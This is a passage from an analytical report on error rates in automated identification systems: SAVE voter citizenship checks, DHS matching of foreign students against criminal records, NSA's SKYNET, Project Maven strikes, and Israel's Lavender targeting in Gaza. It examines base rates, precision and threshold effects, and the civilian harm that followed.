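| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Texas as a whole | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
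| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved their citizenship. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The county could not establish the status of the other 58, so at least 14% of the flagged voters were citizens, and the share could be as high as 83%.

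The Travis County figure comes from a county filing that urged the department to stop using SAVE on voters. The state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97. The county's first check, in December 2025, had found only 11 of them. The Texas secretary of state's office had sent the lists to counties without checking them against those licence records, and told ProPublica and the Tribune that it was not an investigative agency.

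The statewide figure comes from a press release that Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) quoted in September. Of the 578 voters found to be citizens, 506 were cleared by passport data that USCIS added to SAVE after Texas ran its search. The state referred 117 people to its attorney general. When ProPublica and the Tribune surveyed Texas counties earlier in the year, they could show only that more than 5% of the flagged voters were citizens. The known error rate rose as officials looked at more evidence, and it may rise further because citizens who never answer a letter are not counted among those cleared.

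Missouri's higher rates probably reflect both its early start and its choice of whom to check. It submitted about 6,000 voters whom officials already had reason to suspect, rather than its whole roll. Such a group may well contain many naturalised citizens. In Boone County, the second person on the list was a man whom one of the clerk's staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony.

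### The national totals and the 98% accuracy rate

Nationally, SAVE flags a very small share of the voters it checks. By early 2026 seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported roughly 4,200 possible noncitizens, or 0.01%. Putterman cites a January count of around 10,000 people referred for investigation out of 49.5 million registrations checked, or 0.02%. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department had flagged more than 25,000 names by March, and USCIS reported over 60 million voter queries since April 2025. These totals cover different dates and groups of states, and none is a count of confirmed noncitizens.

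The department had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%, according to the same article, published in May. Accuracy had slipped from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The agency told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees. A supporter of the programme said she was "pretty happy" with 98%, while a lawyer for its challengers argued that a one-point drop meant that SAVE wrongly flagged many more citizens.

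But the 2% error rate describes only the manual checks that USCIS employees make when the databases do not confirm a voter's claim to be a citizen, so it would be wrong to apply it to all 60 million queries. That would mean 1.2 million mistakes, far more than the number of people flagged.

Even if checks are 98% accurate, fewer than 98% of flagged voters may be noncitizens. Suppose employees check 100,000 voters by hand, confirm 91,000 as citizens and report 9,000 as noncitizens. At 98% accuracy, they make 2,000 mistakes. If every mistake is a citizen reported as a noncitizen, 22% of the 9,000 reports are wrong.

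A similar proportion has since turned up in practice. In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a study of four jurisdictions for which it had detailed data. *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and that 22% of those flagged were citizens. The think tank considers the true share "likely higher". It concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole judge of citizenship but is useful as an initial screen, since it can confirm that most voters are citizens.

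In July 2026 the department reported about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most had only applied to register and were still in "pending" status (Groves, 2026, *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*). The department may have been right about their citizenship, but it was wrong to call them voters. In September the US Supreme Court allowed use of the overhauled system (NPR, 2026, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*). Election experts expected little immediate effect because the November elections were only weeks away.

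### Notice and a chance to answer

Officials who defend SAVE say a flag starts an inquiry. Brian Broderick, who heads the USCIS division that runs it, told ProPublica and the Tribune that states must determine whether a person may stay on the roll when the tool cannot verify their citizenship. Many states then write to the voter. In Florida, local officials must send a notice within seven days explaining why they have identified the person as ineligible. The voter has 30 days to send proof of citizenship or ask for a hearing.

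A voter notified by letter is in a much better position than a traveller on the terrorist watchlist, whom the government will not tell about the listing. A letter also suits this kind of error because a naturalised citizen usually has a certificate or passport that proves citizenship.

It works less well for people who do not receive the letter, misunderstand it or cannot find the document in time. Denton County removed everyone who missed the deadline, and its elections administrator said he feared that some were eligible. Eligible voters could be reinstated later, but they would first have to learn that they had been removed.

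Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while the state was still checking the results. When reporters asked Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether that was a problem, he called it a "good point". Broderick said at a conference that the department refers people for possible criminal investigation if SAVE flags them as noncitizens. A voter may therefore already have been referred by the time they prove their citizenship to the county.

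### Foreign students: the right person, for the wrong reason

In spring 2025 Homeland Security began what its staff called the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. Officials ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students in batches through the National Crime Information Center, an index that police forces use. They then closed thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the database in which the government and universities track foreign students. Universities told students that they had lost their legal status, and hundreds of them sued.

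The fullest account of the matching comes from a hearing in the case of Akshar Patel, a student in Texas. Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, testified that 10 to 20 employees, helped by contractors, did the work in two to three weeks (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). They got more than 16,000 hits, which further analysis reduced to 13,900 and then to just over 6,400. They sent those 6,400 to the State Department.

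The number of original hits that matched the wrong person is uncertain. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, states that officials reached 6,400 by discarding false matches, which would mean that about 60% of the hits linked records of different people. Watson testified that his staff checked whether the two records belonged to the same person and also sorted hits by charge and outcome, but he did not say how many names they dropped at each step.

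After the lawsuits began, the government rechecked the identities of the 6,400 students and found 23 false matches, or about 0.4%. Nearly all the remaining students were the people listed in the crime index.

However, besides criminals, the index includes people who were arrested but never charged, people whose charges were dismissed, and missing persons. Patel was in it because of a reckless driving citation for speeding. The record showed that the case had been dismissed, and he had already disclosed it to the government at least twice.

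Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, had faced a minor shoplifting charge. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in her *Memorandum Opinion* of March 2026 that the spreadsheet entry used against Bushireddy listed the outcome as "DISMISSED". She also described two other students. Police had arrested one for erratic driving during a medical emergency, and prosecutors dropped the case when they learned that he had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The other had been arrested over a traffic incident but never charged.

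Neither the hearing nor the ruling established how many such cases there were. Some students had more serious records. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which follows the lawsuits, lists a doctoral student with a pending drunk-driving charge. It also lists four students in Michigan who said they had never faced criminal charges in the United States. This evidence is not enough to divide the 6,400 into serious and trivial matters.

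A student can legally lose that status over a crime only after a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than one year in prison. A dismissed charge does not meet this test, even if the student is correctly identified as the person charged.

### Less than a day for 735 names

Watson called the process a "case-by-case review" and said that staff had scrutinised each record for its criminal history. Emails in Patel's case show that Watson sent the State Department a spreadsheet with 735 names at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April 2025, and that a reply came at 3:35 p.m. the next day. One person working without a break would have had less than two minutes per name. Watson did not know how many people had worked on the list.

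The reply listed students with valid visas, which the State Department could revoke, separately from those without. It included a request that Homeland Security close the records of the second group. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security official ordered the records of everyone on both lists closed. Across all the batches, the State Department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas. A government witness in Bushireddy's case estimated that officials had closed about 5,500 records by early May, compared with about six in all of 2024.

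Officials then had to choose a reason from a menu in the student database. For Patel, they chose failure to maintain status, although the government's lawyer told the court that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. The lawyer conceded that this was not the right choice. He said he had no first-hand information, but guessed that officials had picked the only option with a space for typing in details of the crime-index hit. As with the form that put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List, an official's choice resulted in a false statement about a correctly identified person.

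The government argued that closing a record was only a "red flag" for universities and other agencies to follow up, and did not itself end a student's legal status. Judge Sooknanan rejected this argument. On its website, Homeland Security told students whose records it had closed for a violation of status to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The judge ruled that the government had acted arbitrarily and barred it from closing Bushireddy's record again for any reason not found in statute or regulation.

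By then the government had reopened the students' records, a change it announced on 25 April 2025 after many court orders, but it had not restored their visas. A student without a visa can stay and study but needs a new one to return after leaving the country. The database also keeps a permanent history of each closure. American citizens and permanent residents can ask to correct such records under the Privacy Act, but foreign students cannot.

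Nobody had written to the students beforehand. Ana Reyes, the judge in Patel's case, said that if Patel had received a letter, he or his lawyers could have replied that his status was in order, and the dispute could have been avoided.

### A small share of names and a large share of flags

Texas checked 18 million voters and is known to have wrongly flagged 578 citizens, so the average voter's risk of being wrongly flagged was about one in 31,000. But those 578 people make up 21% of everyone flagged, so an official who treats a randomly chosen flagged voter as a noncitizen has at least a 21% chance of being wrong.

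*Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that at least one in five of the voters SAVE flags are flagged wrongly. The subheading's wording, that SAVE wrongly flags "at least one in five voters", is easy to misread as a share of all voters. In Texas alone, that would mean at least 3.6 million people.

The second figure can be large even when the first is tiny because noncitizens on the rolls are rare. The same base-rate effect makes watchlist searches flag many innocent people. If the other 2,146 flagged Texans are all noncitizens, halving their number and using the same tool would raise the share of wrong flags from 21% to 35%. With only 100 noncitizens on the roll, the share would be 85%. A state that has already cleaned its voter roll should therefore expect a larger share of its next flags to be wrong.

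Each programme needs a different remedy for its errors. Crosscheck's were mostly link errors, and four more digits would have removed nearly all of them. SAVE's are mainly status errors, so the extra digits do not help a naturalised citizen whom the software has already identified correctly, but newer passport data cleared 506 people in Texas. The final list of students identified the right person more than 99% of the time, and Bushireddy's entry was both hers and up to date. An official would have had to read the word "dismissed" and compare it with the rule on convictions to spare her.

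## Strikes on patterns of behaviour: Pakistan, Somalia and Syria

Armed forces sometimes attack people whose names they do not know. In a signature strike, they target someone for fitting a description, such as men loading rockets onto a truck. In a personality strike, they target a particular person, as the United States did when it killed the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011.

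A personality strike can hit the wrong man because someone has attached another man's record to him. A signature strike cannot fail in that way, because it targets whoever fits a pattern of behaviour. The risk is that the attacker misjudges a person's status from that pattern. Objects that look like rockets may be water pipes, and men carrying rifles may be guarding a wedding. When the pattern comes from phone records, the attacker may also assume that a phone's owner is carrying it and strike someone else who has it.

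Most US drone attacks have been signature strikes, according to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, he cites a Reuters report on 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% were the kind of leaders or organisers whom the United States could have identified beforehand. He also cites a US official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. That comparison leaves out everyone else who died, so it cannot show how often the signatures identified the right people.

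### SKYNET: phones that behave like a courier's

SKYNET was a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that searched Pakistan's mobile phone records for people carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most public knowledge of its method comes from *SKYNET*, a set of NSA slides dated June 2012 that the American news site The Intercept published in 2015.

The software used metadata, which records when a phone makes or receives calls and which mast it connects to, but not what anyone says. It used this data to calculate 80 features for each phone, such as its movements and its average number of incoming calls a day. It did not look for phones that had called a known suspect, so someone could score highly without ever speaking to one.

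NSA staff had only seven known examples to learn from, each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. They hid each pair in turn, trained the software on the others and tested whether it could pick out the hidden pair from 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target.

A simple method that compared each phone with the average courier wrongly flagged at least 20% of the random phones when analysts set it to miss half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18% at the same miss rate. The staff then added training examples by collecting mobile numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". This reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%, or about eight of the 100,000 phones.

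The miss rate is very uncertain because it rests on seven examples. If the software found four of the seven, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all such couriers it would find runs from about 18% to 90%. The extra training examples may include people who were not couriers, because a number in a report about couriers need not belong to one. The staff also kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns before training the software to recognise travel patterns. The extra examples made the results slightly worse on another measure, which rewards placing the hidden couriers near the top of the ranking.

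The software's true false alarm rate may have been below 0.008%, because that figure assumes that none of the eight phones counted as false alarms belonged to an unknown courier.

### From 100,000 phones to 55 million

The NSA then scored about 55 million phones, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, applied the higher false alarm rate to that population and concluded that SKYNET may have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. The lower rate gives 4,400. Both figures count phones, so the number of people could be smaller, since some people use several.

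The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan. The table assumes there are 100 courier phones, of which the software finds 50. It also assumes that analysts could narrow the search to a smaller group that still contained all 100.

| Phones scored | False flags at 0.18% | Precision | False flags at 0.008% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 million | 99,000 | 0.05% | 4,400 | 1.1% |
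| 1 million | 1,800 | 2.7% | 80 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 180 | 22% | 8 | 86% |

With the same software and the same couriers, precision ranges from about 0.05% to 86%. Reaching 86% would require analysts to know in advance which 100,000 phones to search, and even then the figure is probably too optimistic. The NSA measured its false alarm rate on phones from all over Pakistan, but a border district has more lorry drivers, traders and reporters who travel as couriers do. If the false alarm rate there were 0.08%, ten times the measured rate, precision would fall to 38%.

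A stricter threshold would remove many false flags, but it would also miss couriers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag people who match a set number of attributes. Raising that number reduces false flags very quickly at first, but precision may then level off as the system starts to miss true targets.

### A journalist near the top of the ranking

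One slide labelled the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN". Ahmad Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide correctly gave his employer but also described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan was on a US terrorist watchlist and that the presentation contained no evidence for the claim that he was a member. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had himself interviewed Osama bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist". According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

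If the phone was his, the software had found a man who did travel and make calls like a courier. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that he was "linked" to al-Qaeda in one sense, since he had interviewed bin Laden twice. The metadata could not show whether a man met militants to report on them or to work for them. More phone records of the same type would not have helped, but an analyst could have looked up his broadcasts.

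Because Zaidan was already on a watchlist, his high score could easily have looked like confirmation. In the slides, NSA staff took such agreement as a sign that they were "on the right track". Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for monitoring, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This shows that the software found phones that interested the agency, but a phone monitored by mistake would also have counted as a success. The slides do not establish how many of the other 479 belonged to couriers.

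Zaidan's case came to light because the slide named him and he was well known. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* argues that if a drone kills someone the attacker never identifies, the NSA may never learn that the victim was a journalist.

### What happened after a high score

An article published on the technology site Ars Technica in early 2016 argued that many people killed by drones on the basis of metadata may have been innocent. It cited the leaked slides and a remark by a former director of both the CIA and the NSA: "we kill people based on metadata."

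The slides describe a search for leads and do not show that a high score led to a strike. Staff examined a ranked list rather than everyone above a threshold. A second set of slides, which the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) summarises, puts "analytic triage" after the automated analysis, so people apparently sorted the results. It is also implausible that everyone flagged was a target for killing, because the United States carried out roughly 400 drone strikes in Pakistan in a little over ten years, far fewer than even the 4,400 people wrongly flagged.

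The figure of 99,000 is an estimate of how many phones one version of the software would wrongly flag at one setting, and it does not directly measure deaths. A high score may still have contributed to some strikes. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results, and the courts have not settled the question. SPYSCAPE reports that an American who believed the United States was trying to kill him brought a related case, which a judge dismissed after the government invoked state secrets.

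Phone data could also help an attacker decide where to aim. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, relayed reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks that software, rather than human informants, was determining where drones struck in Pakistan. This public evidence is thin. A strike aimed at a phone's signal could hit the wrong person if the suspect has lent the phone to someone else, and somebody would have to see or hear the person holding it to catch the mistake.

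### Which signatures are enough

Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, gave the first detailed classification of signatures under international law. In a lecture that the UCLA International Institute (2013) summarised, he asked of each strike whether the signature was legally sufficient to make someone who fits it a lawful target, and whether there was enough evidence that this person fit it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

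He examined several of the 14 or more signatures the United States had used. He accepted strikes on people transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds, though a mainly civilian compound is a lawful target only while fighters use it for military purposes. He rejected three outright: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, "consorting" with known militants, and travelling in trucks with a group of armed men through al-Qaeda-controlled territory.

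"Facilitating" terrorism could make someone a lawful target, depending on what the word covers. In Heller's view, guiding an armed group or bringing it ammunition during fighting would be enough, but recruiting, raising money or giving fighters food and lodging would not.

Suppose a drone films twelve men with rifles in three pick-up trucks on a road that al-Qaeda controls. The video may show the trucks and rifles clearly, but Heller noted that nearly all men in Yemen are armed. If every fighter and 90% of other men carry a rifle, seeing a rifle multiplies the odds that a man is a fighter by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A mortar in the back of a truck would be much stronger evidence because few civilians own one, and the men might then fall under the weapons-transport signature that Heller accepts.

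Being a man of military age in a known area is even weaker evidence. If 5,000 such men live in a valley and 250 are fighters, the signature matches all 5,000, and only 5% of the men it matches are fighters. Software that classifies people by size and gait, as in Airwars' invented chain, could apply this signature faster without making it more informative.

If civilians have fled and only 300 men remain, including all 250 fighters, the proportion of fighters rises to 83%. The attacker needs separate evidence of who has left to rely on this higher figure, and even then the 50 civilians who stayed are still protected.

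These patterns could form part of a stronger case that someone belongs to an armed group. Heller said that establishing membership requires watching the person over time, along with intercepted communications and human sources. But most signature strikes killed low- and middle-level militants, and agencies are unlikely to spend that much effort on them. Informants were also scarce in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen.

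The United States has held that the law of war governs all its signature strikes. Heller disagrees, and concludes that most of the strikes the law of war would permit still violate human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing. One reader of his blog post questioned whether killing a bystander by a good-faith mistake necessarily violates human rights law. Another, Lesley Wexler, suggested that he state whether the United States accepts Articles 50 to 53 of Additional Protocol I as binding customary law. This matters because Heller questioned whether the United States demands enough evidence to overcome Article 50's presumption that a person is a civilian.

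### Project Maven in Somalia

The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images. Palantir supplies the software that displays the results alongside other intelligence. Supporters expected Maven to make strikes more accurate. Shabibi's (2026) investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that it did.

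Airwars' version of the article, *Maven's dawn* (2026), dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017, based on journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The investigation compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The table uses the counts given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

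| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

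The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to a little over one in five (about 32 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The figures are therefore weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous, and they do not support the claim that Maven made them safer.

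Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without any AI. Maven could also have added to the number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster, but comparing totals cannot separate its effect from that of the new rules.

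The counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. Airwars' archived page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007, but the two periods in the table add up to 104. The comparison covers alleged strikes, so it probably includes some that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), which uses Airwars data, reports that the US military's Africa Command had claimed 245 of 329 likely US strikes.

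Official casualty figures cannot be relied on. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed by its strike near El Buur in April 2018. The command first announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to correct this, according to The Intercept (2019). The Pentagon's investigation, later published by The Intercept (2023), found that those involved had followed standard procedures.

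DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports a record 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, after Trump again loosened the rules. US Africa Command had acknowledged another 106 in 2026 by 3 December, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), but it had stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

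### Which strikes used AI

A better test of Maven would compare similar strikes carried out with and without it, under the same rules. That requires a record of which strikes used it. The number of strikes that did is classified, and the military may not always know whether a particular strike used it.

In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was among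 the 85.

The comparison is also becoming harder to make because few strikes now happen without the software. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, since the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. "Detection accuracy" could mean the share of vehicles the software found or the share of its alerts that were correct. Missed vehicles and false alerts pose different dangers, and neither measure shows whether the people in a correctly detected vehicle are fighters.

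### The farm workers at Barisha

That distinction was crucial in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. While US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press. They passed about 300 metres from the raid.

Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the three men. Barakat lost his right arm, and his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

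The software correctly detected a vehicle, and a more accurate detector would have found it too. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat said, the error was to treat a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Signature strikes rely on the same inference, though here the commander had to make it in the middle of an operation.

This case is better evidence about cause than the Somalia totals. If Manson's account is correct, the troops would probably not have attacked when they did without Maven's alert, because nobody had noticed the vehicle. It remains unclear what the commander knew about the vehicle and why it seemed hostile. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

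## Lavender and the target lists in Gaza

The US military could not say whether AI had helped to choose the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. More is known about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, because officers who worked with it have talked to journalists. The main source is *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham anonymously quoted six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets for assassination. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

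### How the officers described the system

In earlier wars, according to the officers, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank, as a target who could be bombed at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were, so Lavender was meant to identify them.

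Staff gave the software data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it picked out features they had in common. It then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the method was probably "positive unlabeled learning", based on a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. In this kind of learning, some people are labelled "militant" and everyone else is unlabelled, because nobody knows which of them are militants. An unlabelled man who scores highly may be a militant the army had missed or a civilian who resembles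 one. Nobody can tell which from the training data, so someone has to investigate a sample of the high scorers.

A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander suggests features for such a "target machine", without naming Lavender. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender relied on features like the last two, the war would have made them less informative. Suppose that in peacetime half of all militants change phones often, but only 5% of other people do. Changing phones often then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If the shares rise to 80% and 60% during a war, the multiplier falls to about 1.3. Moving house would also have become less informative after 13 October 2023, when the army ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes.

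Officers chose and adjusted the score above which a person became a potential target. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system listed 37,000 people at its peak. Four of the six officers gave roughly that number.

The officers said the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war. From then on, staff only had to check that a junior suspect was male, on the assumption that the armed groups' military wings have no women, so a female target was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, which was enough to tell whether the voice was a man's or a woman's.

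A separate system, "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of listed people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's house, which the army could then bomb. Abraham's sources said fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said he added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that tracks phones in this way, but could not confirm further technical details.

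### What the Israeli military stated

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answered these claims in a statement to The Guardian, and gave a similar answer to +972. The two accounts differ as follows:

| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | IDF statements |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | AI that scores how likely each resident is to be a militant | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
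| What it produces | A list of up to 37,000 people to attack | Information on militants, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Checks on junior suspects | Whether the person is male | An analyst's independent examination of each target |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit for each junior suspect, at times 15 or 20 | A separate assessment for each target |

The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the talk by Unit 8200's head of AI. According to Abraham, the speaker's slides showed a machine rating Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, and the speaker said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions. The NZ Herald likewise describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that predicts the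 percentage likelihood that a Palestinian belongs to a militant group.

The accounts of human checks are easier to reconcile. The IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did under pressure, so both accounts can be true if the officers did not follow the directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), which compares the two versions, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

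There is good evidence that Israel had a tool for scoring people, but the claim that officers obeyed it almost blindly rests on the anonymous interviews, which disagree in places. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Others said that automatic use of the list began after about two weeks, and that tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems a few weeks after that. The disagreement makes it less likely that the officers had rehearsed a common story, but it leaves unclear how many strikes followed from a Lavender score.

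UN figures from the first month offer some independent support for the claim that Israel bombed families at home. More than half of the dead, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families. The figures do not show how the army chose the houses, and a different system, The Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It also cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

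### Ten per cent of what?

Before the army approved automatic use, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The widely quoted 10% error rate comes from this check.

The 90% is Lavender's precision, because the sample came from people the software had already selected. The remaining 10% is not a false match rate, which would mean that Lavender flagged one in ten of the people who were not militants. The list is too short for that. If about a quarter of Gaza's residents were adult men, there were roughly 575,000 of them. Even if 40,000 were militants, a 10% false match rate among the other 535,000 would produce 53,500 false flags, far more than the 37,000 names on the whole list. The same objection holds for any population with more than 370,000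 men who were not militants.

If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, the false match rate among those 535,000 men was about 0.7%. SKYNET's measured rates in Pakistan were lower, but nearly everyone it flagged across the country would have been the wrong person because the assumed base rate was so low. In Gaza, if nine-tenths of the people on Lavender's list were militants, then at least one in 17 adult men was a militant.

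At best, the sample could measure how many of the selected people had the link the checkers were looking for, not how many militants the software had missed.

### When 3,700 would be the right number

At a ten per cent error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the longest version of the list were wrong. That is a reasonable first estimate only if the sample was accurate, the checkers used the right definition of a militant and the error rate stayed the same as the list grew.

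The sample's size matters least. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000 people on the list.

The definition could matter much more. The staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which at the time also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. Under the narrower test in the IDF's own statement, a lawful target is a member of an armed group such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who directly participates in hostilities. If 270 of the 300 people had some link to Hamas, but 30 of these were policemen or rescue workers, the checkers would have reported 10% errors, although 20% of the sample were not fighters. Twenty percent of the full list would be 7,400 people.

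It is also unclear whether the checkers looked beyond the phone records the software had used. If they did not, they would have missed any phone attributed to the wrong man.

Then there is the threshold. The staff took their sample about two weeks into the war, and officers later raised and lowered the required score according to how many targets they needed. If the scores carry any information, the people just below a threshold are less likely to be militants than those above it. In the following invented example, a strict threshold yields 20,000 names with the reported precision, and a looser one adds 17,000 more with a precision of 60%:

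| Part of the list | Names | Militants | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by the looser threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

The 90% figure comes from the shorter list. Nothing in the reporting shows that the army took a new sample each time it moved the threshold.

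The number of wrongly listed men could be lower than 3,700 if some of the people wrongly listed in the sample were women, because the check on sex would have removed women before a strike. If half were women, for example, 1,850 wrongly listed men would remain.

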